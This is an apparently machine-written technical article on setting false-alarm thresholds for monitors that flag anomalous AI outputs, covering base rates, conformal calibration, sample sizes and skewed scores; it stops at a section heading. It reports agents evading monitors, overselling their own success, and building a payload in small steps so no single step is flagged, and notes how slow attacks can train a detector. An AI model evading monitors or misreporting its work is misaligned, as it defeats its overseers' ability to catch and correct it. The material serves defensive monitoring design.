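# Choosing thresholds for flagging anomalous model outputs when reference data are unrepresentative

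## What an anomaly threshold does and where it can come from

A monitor is a program that runs alongside an AI system and picks out outputs that somebody should review. It gives each output an anomaly score, which is higher the more unusual or suspicious the output looks. The monitor flags outputs that score above a threshold and lets the rest pass. People often choose the threshold by looking at the scores of outputs they believe to be normal. If those outputs differ from what the system later produces for real users, a threshold that looked sensible in testing can give reviewers far too many false alarms or miss most of the harmful outputs.

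The practice is older than language models. Computer-security researchers have worked on programs that spot break-ins since about 1980, and Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes the two main strategies. Signature detection searches for known bad patterns that engineers have listed in advance. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. It can catch an attack that nobody has described yet, which also makes it appealing for monitoring AI systems, but a great many unusual things are harmless.

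### From score to flag

The detector that produces the scores can be, for example, a second language model that reads a transcript and rates it. It can also be a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the internal numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, whatever the detector, the operator deploys "a score, an aggregation rule, and a threshold". The aggregation rule, which combines scores, matters because an AI agent may take dozens of steps on one task, each with its own score, while the reviewer opens a single case. The alarm unit is the item by which false alarms are counted, such as an output, a conversation or a task.

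Suppose a monitor flags 5% of harmless steps, and flags a task if any of its steps crosses the threshold. If the steps are independent, the monitor flags a harmless ten-step task with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and a harmless twenty-step task with probability 64%. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts steps or tasks. Scoring steps individually can also miss harmful behavior that is spread across several steps. The technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a case from OpenAI's internal monitoring in which a coding agent built a payload in small pieces, so that no single step looked obviously problematic.

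Four quantities describe how a threshold performs. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases that the monitor flags; it is *nominal* when it is the target and *realised* when somebody measures it on other data. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. Lowering the threshold can only push both of these up. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. Axelsson called precision the "Bayesian detection rate", since it follows from the other three by Bayes' theorem. With base rate *b*, detection rate *D* and false-positive rate *F*:

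precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

A developer can estimate *D* and *F* on a test set of known cases. Calculating precision also requires *b*, which depends on what happens in deployment.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its monitor has a 1% false positive rate and an 80% detection rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
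|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8%. Catching all 100 harmful outputs at the same FPR would raise it to only about 1%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise precision to about 7%. For half the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one false flag for every 12,500 normal outputs.

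Ignoring how rare something is when judging an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He applies the same reasoning to a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the detector flags all 20, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only two-thirds of the alarms are genuine. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are. Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop responding long before the share fell that low, but his evidence on human tolerance came from power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

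How rare harm is depends heavily on what one counts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents from the public dataset SWE-chat and from internal traffic. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a review process without permission, and 1.8% contained severe overselling of the agent's own success. At a base rate of 1.9%, the same monitor, with its 1% FPR and 80% detection, would have a precision of about 61%. Some harms are much rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more samples. Developers may never see such an answer in testing, but it will still occur with enough users.

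Even at a higher base rate, a monitor that raises many false alarms has low precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can tell from an agent's early steps that it is heading for an unethical act, assumes a base rate of 8%. At that rate, a detector with 90% detection and a 10% false positive rate has a precision of 44%. The paper acknowledges that the 8% is a stand-in. It is roughly the share of user queries that are malicious, and nobody has shown that models misbehave at the same rate. Under that assumption, the language model GPT-5.4 made no false flags but missed 31% of the unethical cases, while Gemma3-27B missed 14% and had a precision of 35%.

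### Why a good ranking is not yet a threshold

Research on monitors commonly reports a different number, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

Here *S*⁺ is the score of the harmful case and *S*⁻ that of the normal one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The formula includes neither a threshold nor a base rate. It averages over all pairs of harmful and normal cases, whereas an operator with a 1% FPR cares only about how harmful cases compare with the highest-scoring 1% of normal ones.

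Gao shows how much a probe's AUROC can differ from its detection rate at a fixed threshold. On AgentDojo, a test in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, one probe reached an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold that Gao had fixed beforehand for a 5% FPR, it caught none of the 38 cases containing unsafe behaviour. The exact zero should be treated with some caution, because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts but the alarms over cases of up to ten attempts, and 38 cases was just below the study's own minimum of 40. On a separate set of high-stakes prompts, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 detected 64% at its 5% setting. That result is less bad than it seems, because the threshold turned out stricter than intended and flagged under 1% of normal inputs. Still, nobody could have worked out any of these detection rates from the AUROC.

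### Three ways to place the threshold

An operator can set a threshold using normal cases alone. They pick a reference population, the set of cases that defines normal, and set the threshold so that a chosen share of its scores, say 1%, lies above it. This is called a percentile threshold, and it flags outputs whose scores would be rare in the reference population. It needs no examples of harm, which helps when nobody has seen the harm yet. It also roughly fixes the workload, at about 10,000 flags a day in the running example, whether or not the assistant did anything dangerous. The percentile has to be one of individual scores, which is easy to get wrong. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists among its options the sample mean plus or minus 1.96σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation and *n* the sample size. That is a range for the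 mean, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 scores from a bell-shaped distribution, about 49% of single outputs would lie above its upper end.

If the operator knows what happened after past outputs, they can set an outcome-linked cutoff, placed where the risk or cost of harm justifies acting. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through the case of a language model that drafts customer-service replies and mixes up names in 2% of queries. It assumes that a mix-up that reaches the customer costs $50 and that a senior agent's needless review of a correct draft costs $0.42. If a review always catches the error, and only needless reviews cost anything, flagging a draft saves money on average when the chance of a mix-up exceeds 0.42/50.42, or 0.8%. That is about the precision in the running example, so a monitor whose flags are wrong 99 times in 100 could roughly break even. The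 cheapest arrangement also depends on the base rate of mix-ups. At 2% it was one detector with a high threshold, and at 20% it was flagging whenever either of two detectors fired.

Flags must be right much more often when a false flag does damage. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), a flag interrupts a model partway through its reasoning and prompts it to reconsider. Interrupting sound reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on how forceful the prompt was. Flags therefore had to be right 56% to 59% of the time before monitoring helped. Elsewhere in the same experiments, flags could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still help.

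When outcomes are too rare or too slow to measure, an informed panel or research community can agree on the value at which a result needs attention. This is a consensus threshold. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* counts an answer as harmful when an automatic judge scores it at 0.75 or more, a cutoff the researchers set by definition. Medicine has more formal versions. In *What's in a number*, Gounden and Moodley (2025) describe how an expert panel of the American Diabetes Association revised the blood-sugar criteria for diabetes in 1997. The panel lowered the fasting cutoff from 7.8 to 7.0 mmol/L but kept the cutoff for a second test at 11.1 mmol/L, because many large studies had already used it and changing it would have been disruptive.

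These methods are combined in practice. For example, Sarmah and colleagues propose first asking stakeholders how many errors of each kind they can tolerate, which is a matter of judgement, and then using labelled data to find the matching threshold.

### Rare and harmful come apart

Laboratory medicine uses separate terms for unusual and dangerous results. A reference interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of results from healthy people, so 5% of healthy people fall outside it. A clinical decision limit is a value that studies have tied to a particular risk or disease, although Gounden and Moodley acknowledge that many limits in routine use rest on expert opinion instead.

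HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar levels, shows why both reference intervals and decision limits are necessary. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (Timbrell, 2024) gives its reference interval as 20–42 mmol/mol. Under the decision limits, a result from 40 to 46 indicates an increased risk of diabetes, and a result above 46 indicates diabetes. A result of 41 is therefore ordinary but still a reason for concern, while a result of 44 is unusual but below the limit for diabetes.

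*Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* (Coskun, 2024) makes the same point with glucose, where the upper end of the reference interval is not the cutoff for diagnosing diabetes. It also claims that a decision limit never lies inside the reference interval. The HbA1c figures contradict this, at least if a limit for raised risk counts as a decision limit. A plausible explanation is that people with early diabetes often have no symptoms, so some of them are probably included in the "healthy" sample used to set the interval and raise its upper end.

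AI outputs behave in much the same way. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "rare event" only for something both atypical and important, and either property can occur alone. A request for a recipe in Old Norse verse is atypical but harmless. Severe monitor evasion is harmful but not very atypical, occurring in 1.9% of coding sessions. An operator who flags the most suspicious 1% of coding sessions will miss nearly half of the severe cases, even if the detector ranks every session perfectly.

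### The sample behind the threshold

Operators cannot score a whole reference population, so they set the threshold using the scores of a calibration sample drawn from it. That sample can be too small to give a reliable threshold. With 100 normal outputs, the top 1% is a single output, so another draw of 100 could give a quite different threshold. For a similar reason, clinical laboratories recommend testing at least 120 healthy people to set a reference interval, and Timbrell notes that some specialists consider even that too few.

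A calibration sample of any size is unrepresentative when its scores are distributed differently from those of normal cases in deployment. Timbrell gives the example of vitamin B12. Black people tend to have higher levels than other groups, but the reference intervals come mainly from white populations. A Black patient can therefore be deficient and still fall within the interval, so doctors have probably missed cases. Testing ten times as many white volunteers would only estimate the wrong limit more precisely. Coskun writes that adding data points makes a sample more representative, but this is true only if the new points come from the population the limit is meant for.

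In the running example, suppose the developer calibrates on short English chats, but much of the assistant's work in deployment is long coding tasks, whose harmless outputs score higher. If the realised FPR is 3% instead of the nominal 1%, reviewers get 30,000 false flags a day, and adding another million short chats to the calibration sample would not reduce that number. Gao distinguishes *identifiability*, whether there are enough cases to determine a threshold at all, from *transport*, whether the calibration cases match deployment. Both problems occurred in the study. One dataset had only 23 independent normal cases, too few to certify a threshold even for a 10% FPR. On AgentDojo, the sample was large enough, but the realised rate was still nearly double the 10% target.

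Many detectors compute the score using a further set of examples, the scoring references, which they either compare an output with or learn from. A probe's training data are scoring references. Scoring references affect the score, whereas the calibration sample sets the threshold, so gaps in them cause different problems. If the calibration sample lacks code, the detector may still rank outputs well but have its threshold in the wrong place, and moving the threshold corrects the FPR. If the scoring references lack code, the detector may give high scores to harmless code in general. Calibrating on a representative sample will then raise the threshold until the FPR is back at 1%, and the detector will miss harmful outputs with middling scores.

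The cases used to set the threshold also need to be separate from those used to fit the detector. A detector tends to give its training examples lower anomaly scores than new ones, so a threshold based on them will usually be too low for new outputs. Gao used different cases for the two steps for this reason, but found that 207 of the 969 test requests in one published dataset also appeared in its official training set, and reported results for the other 762 separately. If a detector keeps learning in deployment, an attacker who proceeds slowly enough can train it to treat the attack as normal behaviour, a weakness Axelsson noted in early intrusion detectors.

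## Setting the threshold at a percentile of a reference population

Once the detector is built, the operator scores *m* normal cases that were not used to train it. They sort the scores and choose one by its rank as the threshold. The monitor then flags every output with a strictly higher score. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that without a step like this, people usually don't know how many false alarms a threshold will cause until the system is running. Updating the detector changes the scores, so the operator then has to collect fresh normal cases and calibrate again.

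### The conformal rule

For a target false-positive rate α, the standard choice of position, counting up from the lowest score, is

*k* = ⌈(*m* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 normal outputs and a target of 1%, the formula gives 990.99 before rounding, so the threshold is the 991st score from the bottom, or the 10th from the top. The rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that attach error rates to the output of any model by comparing ranks.

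Capuccini and Pai (2026), in *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control*, give a short proof. If the next output is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 positions when ranked with the calibration scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top *m* + 1 − *k* positions, so the chance of a false alarm is (*m* + 1 − *k*)/(*m* + 1), which is at most α. In the example it is 10/1,001, just under 1%. The proof works for any detector, good or bad, and any distribution of scores.

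This method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, defines as having a distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. If the new case were shuffled in with the calibration cases, you couldn't use the scores to pick it out. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but it fails when the calibration cases are short chats and the deployment cases are long coding tasks. Weighted conformal methods, covered in a later section, try to correct for such differences.

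The same rule can be written with a conformal p-value. In the form that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, adapted here so that high scores are the suspicious ones, an output with score *s* has

*p*(*s*) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*) / (*m* + 1)

If 4 of 1,000 normal outputs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.5%. Flagging every output with a p-value of at most α flags the same outputs as the threshold at position *k*. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*m* + 1), so a 1% target requires at least 99 normal cases. With only 50, the formula puts the threshold at the 51st score, which doesn't exist.

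### Tied scores

Language models that rate text often use only a few round numbers, which makes it hard to set a threshold at a target percentile. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude used 11 different values and GPT-4o used 10. When many legitimate emails share a score, the monitor has to flag all of them or none.

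The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. With Claude's scores, an ordinary threshold tuned on validation data flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. The conformal rule, calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails, flagged 0.8%, but the detection rate fell from 94% to 88%. Chance can hardly explain the 4.0%, because the validation data contained 1,705 legitimate emails. A threshold with a 4% false positive rate should have flagged about 68 of them, and the 1% target allowed only 17. A rule that flags scores equal to the threshold as well as those above it could produce such an error when many emails are tied at the threshold. The procedure therefore flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

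With GPT-4o's scores, the conformal rule flagged only 0.1% of legitimate emails but caught just 56% of the malicious ones, against 89% for the ordinary threshold. Finer scores improved detection in a separate test, where the researchers let GPT-4o's answers vary randomly and averaged three per email. This raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105, and detection under the conformal rule rose from 29% to 73%, with an FPR of about 0.5% in both cases.

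### A guarantee for the threshold in use

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. If the highest scores in that sample happen to be low, the threshold will be too low, and the monitor will raise too many false alarms until someone recalibrates it. Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys one expensive dataset and builds its detector on it. The guarantee limits the average false alarm rate across companies in this position, but the rate at any one of them may be higher.

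A threshold that meets the target FPR on a sample often exceeds it on the population. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 normal cases. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the normal cases. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the sample, did no better.

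To get a guarantee for a single threshold, the operator needs to know how far its true FPR can stray. Let *T*ᵣ be the *r*-th largest of the *m* scores, and let *q* be the share of the whole normal population that scores above it. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, then

*q* ~ Beta(*r*, *m* − *r* + 1)

To see why, replace each calibration score by the share of the normal population that scores higher. That share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. *T*ᵣ then becomes the *r*-th smallest of *m* uniform random numbers, which is known to follow this Beta distribution. Its mean is *r*/(*m* + 1), in line with the conformal guarantee. The chance that the true FPR exceeds the target is

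Pr(*q* > α) = Σ C(*m*, *j*) α*ʲ* (1 − α)*ᵐ*⁻*ʲ*, summed over *j* = 0, …, *r* − 1

This is the chance that fewer than *r* of the calibration cases come from the top α of the population. An operator who wants 95% confidence sets δ = 5% and uses the largest *r* for which the sum is at most δ. If scores are tied, flagging only those strictly above the threshold keeps the result conservative. Statisticians call such a threshold a tolerance limit, a concept whose theory dates from the 1940s.

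For a 1% target, the formula gives these results:

| Normal cases | Threshold under the conformal rule | Chance that its true FPR exceeds 1% | Threshold with 95% confidence | Average true FPR of that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | largest score | 37% | none | – |
| 299 | 3rd largest | 42% | largest score | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10th largest | 46% | 5th largest | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 30th largest | 48% | 21st largest | 0.70% |

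Under the conformal rule, a bigger sample makes it less likely that the true FPR will be far above 1%. The chance that it exceeds 1.5% is 22% with 100 cases, 7% with 1,000 and under 1% with 3,000. A bigger sample doesn't reduce the chance of exceeding 1% at all, because the rule sets the expected FPR so close to 1%.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. That seems reasonable for a 10% target FPR but optimistic for a 1% target. Bates and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the true FPR, as a fraction of the target, is roughly 1/√(*m*α), where *m*α is the number of calibration cases expected above the threshold. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about a tenth of the target at 10% (*m*α = 100) and nearly a third of it at 1% (*m*α =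 10).

All this assumes the operator fixed α beforehand. If they want to choose after looking at several thresholds, they need a bound that holds for all of them at once, and that bound is looser. In an example from Bates and colleagues, which uses 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, this adjustment raises an ordinary p-value of about 0.025 to about 0.038.

### How many normal cases are enough

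The strictest threshold that a sample can supply is its largest score. For *r* = 1 the sum above reduces to (1 − α)*ᵐ*, the chance that none of the *m* cases comes from the top α of the population. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the minimum sample size:

*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up

| Target FPR | Minimum number of independent normal cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
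| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This is why the 23 independent normal cases in one of Gao's datasets were too few to certify even a 10% target. In the running example, half the flags are correct only if the FPR is about 0.008%, and certifying that would take more than 37,000 normal outputs.

Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, works through the case of a factory inspection system with 150 defect-free images. The chance that none of the 150 belongs to the highest-scoring 1% of normal images is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%. Setting the threshold at the largest score in the sample therefore gives only 78% confidence that the FPR is at most 1%, and using any other score gives less. The lowest FPR target that 150 images can support with 95% confidence is 1.98%. An operator could set the threshold above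 the largest score, but would have to guess how far above or assume a shape for the tail of the score distribution.

With the same 150 images, Deng set a threshold for a 10% target at the ninth-largest score. The average true FPR for this threshold is 9/151, or 6.0%, by the Beta formula. On new images from the main dataset, the average FPR ranged from 4.8% to 6.8% across combinations of detector and camera setup. On a second dataset, one of six runs had an FPR of 12.3%, which is compatible with the guarantee because it allowed a 3% chance of exceeding 10% in each run. Detection was much less stable. Over three random splits of the main dataset, one detector's AUROC varied by only about 0.006, but the share of defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

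An operator who has only the minimum number of cases will miss more anomalous outputs than one who has a larger sample. With 299 cases and a 1% target, the true FPR averages 0.33%, only a third of what the target allows. The threshold also depends entirely on the highest-scoring output, so a single harmful output mislabelled as normal can set it.

Calibrating on unlabelled traffic makes this much worse. Among 1,000 coding sessions, about 19 would contain severe monitor evasion. Even if the monitor ranked sessions perfectly, a threshold at the 10th-largest score would fall among those 19, and the monitor would miss about half of such cases.

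### The medical convention

Laboratories that set reference intervals follow nearly the same procedure. In the standard version, which Davis and Hamilton (2021) describe in *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision*, the laboratory sorts the results from at least 120 healthy people and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as its limits. If results differ between men and women, it needs 120 of each. The 95% convention comes from the 5% significance level that statisticians adopted in the early twentieth century, largely for convenience. Some specialists have proposed a 99.8% range, but few laboratories use it.

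The laboratory also gives a 90% confidence interval for each limit, and 120 is the smallest sample from which it can read these intervals directly off the sorted results. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error on each side, so δ = 5%, and with α = 2.5% the minimum-sample formula gives 119. Davis and Hamilton mention a bare minimum of 39 people for distinguishing the 2.5th percentile from the 5th. Thirty-nine is also the smallest sample for which 1/(*m* + 1) is no more than 2.5%, as the conformal rule requires.

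Laboratories, however, report the estimated percentile as the limit and show its uncertainty alongside, whereas an operator who wants 95% confidence moves the threshold outwards to the safe end of the uncertainty range. A laboratory's upper limit from 120 people therefore has a slightly less than even chance of being too low, much like a conformal threshold. This risk is easier to accept in a clinic, where a doctor can see that a result is borderline and repeat the test. When a monitor flags outputs automatically, nobody can make a similar check unless its designers build one in.

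Guidelines also recommend that the confidence interval for a limit be less than a fifth as wide as the reference interval. Davis and Hamilton warn that meeting that recommendation can take far more than 120 people when the results have a long tail. They also warn against setting limits at the mean plus or minus a few standard deviations, which is unreliable when scores are skewed.

### What counts as one case

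A doctor who orders many tests for a healthy patient will probably find something abnormal, because each test has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. Davis and Hamilton therefore advise ordering only the tests that the patient needs. Likewise, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per output has a 40.1% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a task with ten independent outputs.

Outputs within a task are rarely independent, so the 40.1% usually doesn't hold. Gao notes that without independence, the rate for a ten-output task can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if all the false alarms fall in the same few tasks, and 50% if no two share a task. An FPR per output therefore doesn't determine the FPR per task.

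Even a low false positive rate can produce frequent false alarms when a monitor checks data often. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a monitor reads sensor data every 10 seconds and has a threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate, which amounts to about one false alarm every three hours when nothing is wrong.

The remedy is to calibrate on the same unit that raises alarms, which here is the whole task. The operator runs the monitor on normal tasks, keeps the highest score from each, and applies the percentile rule to those scores. A task raises an alarm if and only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole task, however many outputs it has. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) calibrates a failure detector for robots this way, using the highest score from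 each successful attempt at a task.

Capuccini and Pai set a threshold this way to detect impaired e-scooter riders. Their detector updates a running estimate of the rider's impairment once a second, and they set its threshold from the peak estimates in at least 43 sober rides. The lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee was 1/44, or 2.3% of sober rides. At that setting, the detector caught 91% of rides at the higher of two alcohol levels and 50% at the lower. Methods that ignored the dependence between successive readings exceeded their false-alarm limits.

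Calibrating on tasks instead of single outputs turns thousands of outputs into a few hundred cases, but loses almost nothing if the outputs are independent. Certifying an FPR of 5% per task takes 59 tasks, or 590 outputs if each task has ten. Getting the same rate from single outputs would require certifying an FPR of 0.51% per output, which takes 585 outputs. If the outputs are correlated, only the per-task calculation remains valid.

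Correlation can also make a large calibration sample less informative than it seems. Suppose an operator takes 300 outputs from 30 tasks, and the outputs within each task get nearly identical scores. The formula for 300 independent cases gives 95% confidence in a 1% FPR per output, but there are only about 30 independent cases, so the confidence is actually 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. Deng gives the same warning about images from one production batch. The problem also arises in eye clinics, where a person's two eyes tend to give similar results, so 120 eyes from 60 people provide less information than 120 people would. The second eye still adds some information, and Davis and Hamilton use it, but they account for the correlation when calculating confidence intervals.

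Exchangeable cases are enough for the conformal average, but Gao points out that they are not enough for a high-confidence statement about one threshold, so independence matters more for the 95% guarantee.

### What a percentile threshold cannot tell the operator

A percentile threshold flags a fixed share of normal cases whether or not anything is wrong. A p-value of 0.5% means about 1 in 200 normal outputs would look at least as unusual as the one being tested. The probability that the output is harmful also depends on how common harmful outputs are and how they score, so it is not simply 99.5%.

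The guarantee doesn't cover the detection rate either. Deng set the thresholds of three detectors by the same rule for the same 10% target. All three kept their average FPR below 10%, but they caught between 8.9% and 70.7% of the small defects, depending on the detector and the camera setup.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of flags that are false, instead of the share of normal cases that are flagged. It sorts the p-values of a batch of *n* outputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest *j* for which the *j*-th p-value is at most *j*α/*n*, and flags the first *j* outputs. Here α is the tolerated share of flags that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration samples. With α set to 10%, at least 90% of batches that contain only normal outputs produce no flags.

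The procedure still needs many normal cases when harmful outputs are rare. In the running example, catching 80 of the day's 100 harmful outputs with half the flags correct means flagging 160 outputs. To do that, the procedure needs p-values of at most 160 × 0.5/1,000,000, or 0.008%, which requires at least 12,499 normal cases. With 1,000 cases, it would usually flag nothing, even if every harmful output scored higher than all the normal ones.

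## When scores are skewed or heavy-tailed

A percentile threshold depends only on the order of the calibration scores, so it doesn't require their distribution to have a particular shape. Many common rules instead use a formula, such as the mean plus three standard deviations. A formula gives a threshold from even a few dozen scores, but the operator knows its false positive rate only if the scores follow an assumed distribution, usually the bell-shaped normal curve, and anomaly scores often don't follow it.

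### Where the long tail comes from

Many anomaly scores have a lower bound but no upper bound. A distance from typical examples, for instance, can't be negative. A language model's loss on a token is the negative log of the probability it gave that token, so it is near zero for predictable text and can be very large for surprising text. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, call this kind of score a surprisal. It is skewed even when the data are normally distributed. If *y* has a standard normal distribution, its surprisal is a constant plus *y*²/2, which has a long right tail. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean would flag 2.2% of these surprisals, compared with 0.135% of normally distributed scores.

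Taking the highest score over many tokens or steps tends to add skew, because one odd token is enough to give the whole output a high score. *DANTE* (Cirfeta, 2026) uses a similar method to search gravitational-wave recordings for unusual disturbances. It turns each 32-second segment into an image, cuts the image into 1,369 patches and averages the scores of the 68 most unusual ones. The scores of 150,000 ordinary segments were strongly skewed. Averaging over all the patches would usually bring the scores closer to a bell curve, but a short disturbance would then have little effect on the average.

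### One skewed score, three rules

Suppose the scores of normal outputs are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal curve, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a median of 1, a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.16. Three common rules give these results:

| Rule | Threshold | Normal cases flagged | Share flagged if scores were normal |
|---|---|---|---|
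| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 8.13 | 1.8% | 0.135% |
| Upper boxplot fence | 4.14 | 7.8% | 0.35% |
| Median + 3 scaled median absolute deviations | 3.66 | 9.7% | 0.135% |

The first threshold is 1.65 + 3 × 2.16 = 8.13. Its natural logarithm is 2.10, and a standard normal variable exceeds 2.10 about 1.8% of the time. In the running example of an assistant with a million outputs a day, that means about 18,000 false flags a day instead of 1,350.

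The boxplot fence lies 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. The quartiles are 0.51 and 1.96, so the fence is at 1.96 + 1.5 × 1.45. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the scores from their own median, here 0.599. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 0.888 and makes it match the standard deviation when the scores are normal. The third threshold is three scaled MADs above the median, or 1 + 3 × 0.888. Leaving out the factor of 1.4826 is a serious mistake. By a formula that Hyndman and Frazier give, limits set three unscaled MADs on either side of the median exclude 4.3% of cases even when the data are normal.

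The boxplot and MAD rules do worst here, although statisticians designed them to be robust. They take their scale from the middle of the distribution, so a few harmful outputs in the calibration sample hardly affect them, but neither does the long tail of normal outputs. They also work poorly when scores form two clusters, as short chats and long coding tasks might. In a simulation by Hyndman and Frazier, 990 values came from two well-separated clusters and 10 anomalies lay between them. The MAD rule flagged nothing, because the gap between the clusters had inflated the MAD.

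Skew can also prevent a threshold from catching unusually low scores, which matter when, for example, a very low loss suggests that a model is repeating memorised text. Flagging scores more than two standard deviations below the mean would put the threshold here at −2.67. Lognormal scores are never negative, so the rule would never flag one. The same rule would flag 2.3% of normally distributed scores.

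The size of the error also depends on the target. An operator who sets the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the lognormal scores, using the normal curve to decide how many standard deviations to add, gets these results:

| Target FPR | Threshold from the normal curve | Correct threshold | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.42 | 3.60 | 6.9% |
| 5% | 5.20 | 5.18 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 6.68 | 10.24 | 2.9% |
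| 0.1% | 8.33 | 21.98 | 1.7% |

The rule happens to be almost exactly right when the target false-alarm rate is 5%. Someone who tested it only at that target might trust it at 0.1%, where it raises 17 times as many false alarms as intended.

### Tests of bell-curve thresholds

Ferrari and Nicolodi (2026), in *Moment-Based Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Mixed Data*, test a score that is a weighted sum of how far a case departs from the reference population on each of many features. A normal threshold is a reasonable choice for this score because such sums often approach a bell curve. In simulations with 150 reference cases and a 5% target, the actual rate was 2.5% to 5.6% when the features were a balanced mix of types. When 70% of the features were strongly skewed, the rate was 2.9% to 4.6% with 20 or 30 features but 7.6% to 9.5% with 200 or 300. The threshold worked well when the researchers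 supplied the true correlations between features, so they suspect that skew made the correlations harder to estimate, which distorted the score before the threshold was applied.

Ferrari and Nicolodi's results on real patients were much worse. They took one genetic subtype of leukaemia as the reference population and held out 20 of its 102 patients at a time. The threshold for a 10% target flagged 38% of the held-out reference patients, and the threshold for a 1% target still flagged 33%. A long tail would produce this pattern, but so could fitting a detector with 461 features to only 82 patients, or biological variation within the subtype, which Ferrari and Nicolodi point to. When they fitted a detector to all 102 patients and scored those same patients, the scores looked roughly normal, so a check on the fitting data would have missed the problem.

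Hyndman and Frazier could compare methods more cleanly because they knew the true distribution. They drew 1,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution and estimated how rare the largest ones were. Probabilities from a normal curve were far too small, so ordinary values would have looked like anomalies. Estimates from the observed ranks and from a model fitted only to the tail were both close to the true probabilities.

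Smits (2026), in *Cross-Resolution Analytic Four-Type Interpretable Isolation Forest (CRAFTIIF)*, reports that an adaptive threshold raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, by 38% over a fixed percentile of the training scores. The adaptive rule looks for two groups in the test scores and also uses the MAD. But up to 69% of the data in these benchmarks were anomalous, and in such data F1 can reward flagging far more cases than a fixed percentile would. The comparison also doesn't show whether either rule met a target FPR.

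### Percentiles are safe but jumpy

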